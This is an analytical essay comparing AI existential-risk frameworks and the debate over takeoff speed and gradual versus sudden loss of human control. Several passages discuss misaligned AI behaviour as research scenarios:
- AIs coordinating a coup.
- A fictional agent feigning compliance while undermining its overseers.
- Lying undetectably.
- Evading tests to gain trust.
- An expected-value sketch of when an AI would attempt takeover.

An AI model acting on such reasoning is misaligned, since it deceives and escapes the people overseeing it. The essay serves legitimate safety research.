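*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out a research agenda that deliberately starts from "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence. Prepotent AI would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. AI does not need to be better than people at everything to become prepotent, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. AI might also become unstoppable by persuading nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

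Critch and Krueger argue, in what they call the multiplicity thesis, that a powerful AI serving one owner will soon become many AIs with many owners. In their view, outsiders will want a share of control, the creators may quarrel over how to use the AI, selling copies will be profitable, and rival laboratories will try to build their own version. Grace had made a similar point about copies in 2014, but Critch and Krueger organised an agenda around it. Of their 29 research directions, 12 concern one person and one AI, and the other 17 involve several people, several AIs or both. They observed that most technical work on AI safety until then had dealt with one person and one AI.

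Their catalogue of risks has two tiers. The upper lists five ways people might deploy an AI that humanity cannot survive. In four, a single team builds the system and fails to recognise its power, fails to recognise its bad goals, loses control of its release or releases it on purpose. In the fifth, no single team is responsible. The lower lists four social conditions that make such events more likely: development races, the economic displacement of people, human enfeeblement and poor public discussion of the danger.

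Critch and Krueger trace economic displacement through to extinction, in a scenario much like the production web that Critch published a year later. They explain that an economy run by machines would be deadly because humans survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, air and water, while machines tolerate far more. Unless somebody enforces limits, the machine economy's waste or use of resources will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. The account is only a few paragraphs long, but it names a mechanism at each stage, which the early catalogues rarely did for a gradual route.

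Two of Critch and Krueger's definitions still exclude some gradual routes. One counts only human extinction, so a loss of control that leaves people comfortable falls outside their agenda. The other sets aside futures in which people could prevent their own extinction at every point but never do. They say this possibility may be very important, and it resembles what happens when a society keeps putting off the sacrifices needed to take back control.

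### What researchers considered likely

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers how much weight they gave to different routes. In August 2020 they contacted 135 people, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents imagined that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each of these explanations:

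- One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Carlier and colleagues labelled this "Superintelligence".
- Several influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's account of a sudden breakdown.
- AIs pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence, as in Christiano's slow drift.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

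The median estimate of each named scenario's share of the total risk was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for all other scenarios together was 20%. The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for the rest. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and gave slow drift 15% of that, would put the chance of a catastrophe from slow drift at 1.5%.

The classic story of one AI taking over therefore received about as much weight as each of its alternatives, although researchers had studied it far more. Slow drift did not replace it, since the median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50%, and of these only the drift scenario is clearly gradual.

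Individual answers varied widely. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to three or more scenarios. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty). The scenarios also overlap, since a war could start because several AIs failed. The results are good evidence that opinion had spread out by 2020, but not that it had settled on a gradual route.

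### Competition as a main category

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It matches these respectively to intentional, environmental, accidental and internal causes, citing Yampolskiy's taxonomy for the distinction. Yampolskiy's examples of environmental causes included a cosmic ray, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use the term to mean pressure from competitors.

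They give this pressure more space than any early catalogue did, and call a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. In their military example, automating weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, while refusing to automate means a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation removes the risk of defeat, a leader will prefer it whenever

0.10 × harm of extinction < 0.99 × harm of defeat,

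or whenever extinction seems less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. A leader who counts only harm to one country might think so. Anyone who counts the rest of humanity probably would not, but the rest of humanity doesn't make the decision.

Companies face a milder version of this choice. Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months to compete with imported cars, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar haste with AI, followed by a "gradual slide into dependence" as people hand over one function after another for convenience. This is made worse by natural selection, which requires only variation, inheritance and different rates of spread. AIs have all three, because developers build new systems from the most successful old ones. Systems that are hard to switch off, perhaps because a power grid depends on them or users love them,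 will tend to become more common.

This account is again weakest at its ending. In its story of an autonomous economy, people lose the skills to govern themselves, and the AIs' selfish traits eventually have "catastrophic consequences" that the story doesn't describe. Sotala's 2018 story of a gradual takeover stopped at nearly the same point.

An AI race can also lead to a sudden failure, since a company in a hurry may release a badly designed system that seizes power by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss such combinations. So a chapter on competition does not necessarily cover gradual failure, although this one does.

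### Sorting 1,725 risks

Yampolskiy's matrix had a second descendant, the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere first released in 2024. In the current version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collect 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. To sort them by cause, they took Yampolskiy's arrangement, tried to fit the risks into it and revised it until they could classify nearly all those with enough detail. The result asks three questions about each risk:

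- **Entity:** does a human decision cause it, or an AI's?
- **Intent:** is the harm an expected result of pursuing some goal, or an unexpected one?
- **Timing:** does it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also allows the answer "other", for instance when people and AI cause the harm together. Yampolskiy had also asked about timing, but combined the questions of who and why in a single list of causes. Separating them makes room for a gradual handover, which would usually count as a human decision with unintended results after deployment. But a doctor's trust in a faulty diagnosis would get the same classification, so the scheme doesn't distinguish gradual failure from an ordinary mistake.

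Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks they could classify to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These figures count entries in published lists, so they measure how often risks are listed rather than how likely they are.

Slattery and colleagues built a separate taxonomy to record what people stand to lose, which the causal scheme leaves out. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and it started from an earlier list of harms from language models. Several subdomains describe parts of a gradual route. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" falls under human–computer interaction, competition, concentrated power and failures of governance fall under socioeconomic harm, and risks from interactions among many AIs fall under system safety.

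This gives researchers names for the parts, but it also separates them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger lies in how each loss leads to the next. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. It could therefore include every stage of gradual disempowerment without showing how one leads to another.

The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks, or about five of the 74, include risks from many interacting AIs. Such risks receive more attention than that figure suggests, because the repository excludes book chapters, such as Sotala's, and documents about a single category of risk. The repository is also of little use for tracking change over time, since all but five of its documents appeared after 2020.

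### Loss of control and loss of autonomy

Governments now have a shared reference on these questions, the International AI Safety Report. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes the new edition, which more than 100 experts produced to inform diplomatic talks at a summit in India. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, the report covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliable output, and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market.

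ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be very difficult or impossible. Misaligned goals make this more likely. Experts disagree sharply about the danger, and some call it implausible. On systemic risks, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes early signs that total employment may not fall, although demand for beginners in creative professions is declining.

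A gradual handover fits neither heading well. If every AI does what its owner asks, nothing has malfunctioned and each system is under somebody's control, even if nobody can steer the economy as a whole. "Autonomy" comes closer, but a person can lose the habit of independent judgement in a society that still governs itself. The report's main headings thus cover both sudden and everyday loss of control, but there is no separate heading for a permanent loss that builds up across institutions.

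### Before and after

The table below asks the later frameworks roughly the same questions as the earlier table asked the catalogues of 2013 to 2018.

| Framework | Is a gradual or multi-actor route a top-level category? | How far do the authors develop it? | Does the framework require takeoff or decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Yes, as structural risk | Well for war and accidents, not for gradual loss of control | No |
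| Critch and Krueger (2020) | Partly; uncoordinated development is in the upper tier, displacement and enfeeblement in the lower | As far as extinction, in a few paragraphs | No, but AI as a whole must become unstoppable |
| Dafoe, three perspectives (2020) | Yes, in two of the three | Briefly, through examples | Only the superintelligence perspective leans on them |
| Carlier and colleagues (2021) | Yes, as one of five scenarios | In a sentence, relying on Christiano's essay | Only one scenario does |
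| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Yes, as the AI race | At length for competition and dependence, vaguely for the final harm | No |
| Slattery and colleagues (2024, 2026) | In pieces, across several domains | In short definitions | No |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Partly, under systemic risks | As effects on work and autonomy | No |

The largest change is that gradual routes now rank higher. Some early catalogues barely mentioned them or kept them apart from the main argument. The later frameworks all include them, and none makes a single system's decisive advantage a condition for everything else. Explanations of how gradual routes lead to failure improved less. Critch and Krueger explain how a handover could end in extinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain the competitive pressure in detail, but most of the others offer only a definition or a few examples.

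Part of the difference comes from scope. Most of the early catalogues listed ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas the repository and the international report also cover harms such as fraud and job losses, and a broader list will include more risks of every kind. The later frameworks also draw on one another. Dafoe worked on two of them, the repository collects other people's lists, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* takes most of its points from earlier work by Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

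Gradual routes cannot yet be called central, especially in the rules that developers follow. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for providers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code never defines that term. The code names four risks that every such provider should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

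Sixteen AI developers also made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frontier safety frameworks. These mostly call for stronger safeguards when a single model reaches a set capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The two wholesalers' AIs could stay below every such threshold while people in the country forgot how to supply its shops themselves.

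This doesn't prove that regulators or companies consider gradual failure unlikely. A developer can test its own model, but it can't measure how much a whole economy depends on AI, and no single company could bring that dependence back below a limit. Risk assessment methods favour the same narrow focus. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. The possible failures of general-purpose AI cannot be listed this way, and current methods cannot handle all the variables and their interactions. The group's research agenda concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control, and leaves out job displacement. A route with a short, definite chain of events is easier to model, as it was for Barrett and Baum in 2016.

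### Why the categories changed

Among those who proposed the new categories, Dafoe comes closest to attributing them to expectations of a slower takeoff. He wrote in 2020 that the superintelligence perspective is most useful for scenarios with a fast takeoff, and that critics often think it assumes too much about advanced AI. The more someone expects a single system to gain a decisive advantage through rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build that system. But Dafoe did not claim that a fast takeoff had become unlikely. He recommended a mixture of research because nobody knew which kind of risk would matter most.

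Dafoe also suggested that people worried about extinction had preferred the superintelligence perspective partly because it describes new and concrete ways for humans to lose all their power, with a cause close to the harm. This supports the idea that authors favoured stories about one system partly because such stories are easier to tell.

Critch and Krueger rejected a different assumption, that AI capability would be concentrated in one system. They avoided assuming superintelligence because they considered it unnecessary, and they expected many systems because people would copy and sell a powerful AI. This expectation assumes that copying happens before the first system gets too far ahead, so a three-day takeoff would undermine it, but they do not defend any forecast of takeoff speed.

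Hendrycks and colleagues give the best evidence that gradual failure does not depend on slow progress. They discuss the slide into dependence alongside a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, do the work of a million human researchers and make decades of progress in a few months. They treat rapid acceleration and gradual dependence as results of the same competition.

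The reasons authors do give have more to do with existing harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite a fatal car crash from the previous year. Hendrycks and colleagues write that concentrated power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation are causing harm now, and that AI could make each bad enough to prevent recovery. They conclude that work on existential risk should include broad social measures as well as research on controlling AI. Slattery and colleagues base their domains on a list of harms from language models.

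Policy audiences also influenced this shift. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote after a year in which governments held dozens of hearings on AI and adopted nearly 20 national plans. They objected that officials who think only about accidents and misuse will focus on the last step before the harm, where they can punish a culprit or restrict a product, rather than on the incentives that made the harm likely. Legislators can act on those incentives whether takeoff is fast or slow.

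The range of disciplines also grew, which fits the earlier suggestion that the field came to include different people. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science, and the article asked for more social scientists and historians, who often study how bad outcomes such as segregation or climate change arise without anyone intending them. A political scientist is more likely than an engineer to ask what pressures everyone was under instead of looking for a faulty component.

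Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because an author writing for legislators has little reason to discuss takeoff even if a change of mind about it prompted the work. The survey is also inconclusive. It found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since they entered the field, but Carlier and colleagues warn that respondents may have done so because they came to expect another catastrophe first, not because they doubted fast takeoff. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years, and anyone who divides the same total risk among more scenarios will usually give less to the original one. To separate these explanations, the survey would have had to ask how likely respondents considered a fast takeoff, both when they entered the field and in 2020.

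## Where takeoff speed does not settle the kind of failure

Even if Carlier and colleagues had asked respondents how fast they expected takeoff to be, the answers would not have shown how each person expected humans to lose control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how takeoff speed is usually paired with a kind of failure. In a slow takeoff, political and economic competition among many parties decides the outcome, and nobody can steer it. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, so researchers have to finish their safety methods in advance.

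This is a reasonable first guess, but it conflates how quickly AI improves, how many parties hold power, and how quickly people lose control.

### Four takeoffs, each with two endings

Suppose takeoff lasts either two months or twenty years. Bostrom would call two months moderate, but few legislatures could respond in that time. Suppose also that power ends up either with one project or with many. Each of the four combinations can end in a sudden failure or a gradual one:

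| Takeoff | Sudden failure | Gradual failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Two months, one leader** | The leading company's AI escapes and disables every army within a week. | The AI obeys the company, which now runs the world. Over fifty years its directors stop checking what the AI decides. |
| **Two months, many parties** | A dozen companies' AIs agree on a date and seize power together. | None of the dozen AIs can defeat the others. Their owners compete, and over thirty years they let the AIs make every important decision. |
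| **Twenty years, one leader** | One company stays far enough ahead that its AI can eventually overpower everyone else, and it does. | The company buys its rivals and advises every ministry, until neither governments nor its own staff can overrule its AI. |
| **Twenty years, many parties** | AIs from many companies run banks, power grids and armies, then stop obeying in the same week. | Companies and ministries hand over one decision after another, each to keep up with the rest. |

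Takeoff ends when AI is far beyond human level, but people can keep losing control for decades afterwards. So the earlier argument that a fast takeoff leaves no time for a gradual handover works only if some AI or group takes charge when the takeoff ends.

A list that sorts failures by fast and slow takeoff will usually put the escaped AI under fast and the step-by-step handover under slow. It is likely to leave out the other six cases.

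### Can one project win a slow takeoff?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and reasoned as follows:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade.
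2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.
3. A project can build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, because leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research does. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.
4. The project can afford to keep its discoveries secret, because investors already support AI companies through years of losses.

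The leading project can use everyone else's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so it doesn't have to out-invent the world. This answers part of Hanson's objection that a small project cannot do so. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

A few months later he noticed that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 1,000 secret discoveries and its rival gains 500 discoveries a year from all sources. The rival will need two years to reach the leader's present position. If research then becomes ten times as fast everywhere, the rival gains 5,000 a year and needs only about ten weeks. To keep a two-year lead, the leader would need 10,000 secret discoveries. Faster progress shortens both the lead time a project needs and the lead time it has.

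The size of this effect depends on how much research is public. If every project keeps everything secret, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, as in the earlier example of two projects six months apart. But if the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, most of the acceleration helps its rivals equally. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He recommended leaving his essay out of a collection of the year's best posts.

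Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. One reader suggested that secrets might become easier to keep, relative to the pace of research, because spying depends on people and institutions that don't speed up. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough. A slow takeoff with one winner therefore remains possible. Its likelihood depends heavily on how much research companies publish, which a list sorted by takeoff speed does not show.

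Kokotajlo also changed his mind about which catastrophe was most plausible. He came to favour a version of Christiano's sudden breakdown, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and overthrow the human order in something like a coup. The takeover would be sudden, but it would follow years of fairly smooth progress.

### A danger that needs none of the five properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the case for catastrophic risk from AI without assuming any particular kind of takeoff. The paper distinguishes five properties that people often lump together: speed, discontinuity, concentration, intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement. The first three are familiar from the earlier disputes. Many AI systems could drive an intelligence explosion together, whereas in recursive self-improvement one particular system repeatedly improves itself.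 A hardware overhang could make takeoff fast without either.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AIs that can plan, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks such as science or military strategy. It has six premises, all of which would have to hold by 2070. The first two are that such systems become affordable to build and that people have strong reasons to build and use them. The third is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than ones that merely look good enough to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems do seek power in this way, that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

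None of these steps specifies a takeoff speed or requires a single winner. Carlsmith compares the position people could end up in to that of chimpanzees today. Chimpanzees have no say in how people run the world, even though no single person or institution rules it.

Adamczewski found that the older case needed a jump partly because, with gradual progress, developers could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Carlsmith agrees that such warnings would help, but gives three reasons they might not be enough. Developers may treat only the symptom, for example by punishing an AI for lying, which teaches it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which behaviour would get them caught, so warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. Finally, some companies may go ahead even when everyone knows about the problem, which puts pressure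 on the rest.

Speed still affects how dangerous a takeoff is. Carlsmith expects a rapid takeoff to turn a short lead into a larger advantage and leave less time to correct mistakes. If he is right, speed changes the probability of a failure that can happen in any kind of takeoff. A list of failures sorted by speed would have to include this one under both fast and slow takeoff, or else imply that people who expect a slow takeoff can ignore it.

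### How dependence can prepare a sudden takeover

Carlsmith includes automated factories, laboratories, weapons and power grids among the things that would help an AI gain power, because an AI can control these more easily than ones that need human workers. Companies might automate all of them over decades for ordinary commercial reasons. Each step would look like part of a gradual handover but would also remove an obstacle to a coup.

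Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It will attempt a takeover once its chance of success is above 60%. While people run the ports and power stations, that chance is 5%, so the AI cooperates. Twenty years later other machines run them, and the chance is 70%. The AI now attempts a takeover, although it is no more capable than before. This invented example shows how a sudden takeover could happen even if AI had stopped improving.

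Carlsmith adds that disruption caused by other systems could tip the balance in the same way, as in the sudden breakdown Christiano describes. An AI also doesn't need to be strong enough to dominate the world to do terrible damage. It needs only what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", which is a much lower threshold.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, compresses a similar sequence into a much shorter period. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In 2027, its systems progress from superhuman programming to superhuman research to superintelligence, with only months between stages. Each generation is more capable and harder to supervise than the last. OpenBrain gradually becomes a corporation of AIs, with fewer and fewer human managers, who have less and less influence. One system, Agent-4, appears to comply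 while it undermines its overseers and prepares to shape its successor.

Progress in the AI 2027 scenario is continuous, but the final phase is rapid because AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Rivals matter mainly because fear of losing the race makes caution harder. In the ending where AI kills everyone, it does so only in 2030, well after the first superintelligence. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) discusses why the takeover takes so long. No single label for speed describes the whole scenario, because people inside one company gradually lose influence, research then accelerates sharply, and the violence comes years later.

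The forecasts behind the scenario have since moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 the group reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions change when the rapid phase is likely to start, but a later start doesn't make a takeover more gradual.

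*AI 2040: Plan A*, the next scenario from AI Futures Project, treats the pace partly as a political choice. In the scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If governments can do that, a list of scenarios sorted by speed partly reflects the policies its author expects.

### A fast takeoff that many parties share

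*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that picturing one company developing AGI is misleading, even if progress is rapid. If several companies have similar methods and computing power, they might automate their research within weeks of one another. A year later, each company could own an obedient superintelligence, with none able to dominate the others.

Governments would still have to respond at human speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would require decisions on matters such as the rights of digital beings and who gets resources in space, far faster than human institutions can normally make them. Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law while the world goes through a year's worth of ordinary change every week. By the time the law passes, it will be out of date by more than a century of ordinary change.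 The legislature would have good reason to let an AI write and revise the rules continuously, and each company would have good reason to let its own AI negotiate with the legislature's.

People could then keep their offices and legal rights for decades while gradually losing influence over events. This gradual failure would only be starting when the takeoff ended. As with slower handovers, honest AI advisers might still warn people in time.

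Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore can't dismiss gradual disempowerment for that reason alone. Listing it under "slow takeoff" encourages readers to make this mistake.

### Does the argument of the 2025 book need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. Much of the debate that followed was about whether this conclusion still depends on the fast takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008.

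Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, argued that takeoff speed does matter to the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book, humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence and so cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier objected that this is true only if existing systems differ so much from the dangerous one that studying them teaches researchers little. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she argued, researchers should get more than one attempt. She also complained that the book barely defends fast takeoff, although its story of an AI called Sable relies on one.

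Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reading. In the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. They consider an extremely fast takeoff fairly likely, but treat it mainly as a reason to act early. They note that our ancestors took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon", and astronauts then finished the journey in days. Similarly, people who wait for AI to look dangerous may have very little time left.

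In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for writing about a single AI. Their best guess is that one AI will cross an important threshold first, much as ChatGPT was briefly almost alone in its class. They also say a story with many AIs would have been harder to write and full of distracting detail about rival factions. This second reason is rare first-hand support for the suggestion that authors concentrated on one system partly because such stories are easier to tell. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the number of AIs matters much to the ending, since a group of AIs could also take power at humanity's expense.

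Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, defended the book by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid. If people notice the asteroid late, they get only one chance to deflect it, even if they know a great deal about asteroids and have launched many spacecraft. Similarly, people can learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but that doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to succeed. Harms also saw no reason why several AIs could not take off at about the same time, and pointed out that the book includes a scenario in which thousands of them wait for the right day to act.

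In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her strongest wording and accepted that the book's argument does not need the classic intelligence explosion. She still thought it needed a radical discontinuity to justify its certainty. She argued that no fixed level of intelligence lets an AI take over the world, because its chances also depend on how people and other AIs respond and on practical obstacles such as slow biological experiments. She noted that Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, becomes dangerous after thinking for sixteen hours overnight. One of the book's defenders answered that earlier models had already had similar thoughts and that Sable was the first able to act on them.

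Matthew Barnett, another critic, doubted that there would be a single system that people had to get right the first time. He compared AI with genetically engineered humans who become slightly more capable with each generation. They might gradually fill the top positions in business and government, without any one generation marking the takeover. Developers could likewise release imperfect AIs, observe their failures and improve the next version. Someone replied that the point of no return might come long before any visible takeover, because competition could keep pushing society in a bad direction without a clear warning. The kind of gradual failure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore still happen without a single critical test.

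The philosopher William MacAskill expects rapid AI progress without agreeing with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guessed that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and gave a much larger intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance. But he put the existential risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, and favoured many partial measures over relying on a global ban. One of the book's defenders had said that current safety work was relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would remain insufficient, especially if AI helped with it.

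The two sides are partly defending different claims. Carlsmith's argument supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that misaligned AI can be dangerous without a fast takeoff. Collier has the stronger case on how certain disaster is. A world that has spent years with slightly weaker systems may have better tools, stricter laws and more frightened politicians, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to show in their book that none of this would be enough.

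The "one attempt" claim also depends more on how concentrated control is than on takeoff speed. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that if one AI will control everything, people must align it successfully the first time. This would be just as true if that AI had taken twenty years to build. With many AIs, people might survive one failure, unless the AIs fail together or cooperate against them.

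### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both fast takeoff and the focus on superintelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially where mistakes could be deadly.

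Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. An AI may be very good at a task without having the authority or the means to change much else. They expect people to limit that power through audits, monitoring and restricted access. They argue that a system that followed instructions as literally as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would fail in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They therefore consider catastrophic misalignment too speculative to build policy around, and worry more about inequality, surveillance, job losses and damage to democracy. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could concentrate power and make society more fragile.

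Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly with *AI 2027* about where AI has to spread before it becomes dangerous. Hospitals and courts may adopt it slowly, but an AI company can use its own systems in research as soon as they work, because it has fewer regulators and customers to convince. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a rapid final phase inside that company. To rule out such a phase, Narayanan and Kapoor need their further claim that capability alone gives an AI little power. Carlsmith worries that a system could pass every test in small jobs in order to be given larger ones.

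Their own forecast fits a list sorted by speed better than most, since they expect AI to spread slowly and cause harm gradually. But they expect AI to stay safe partly because people will keep checking these systems and limiting what they can do. If competition led companies and governments to drop those checks one at a time, people could lose control even if AI spread as slowly as electricity did.
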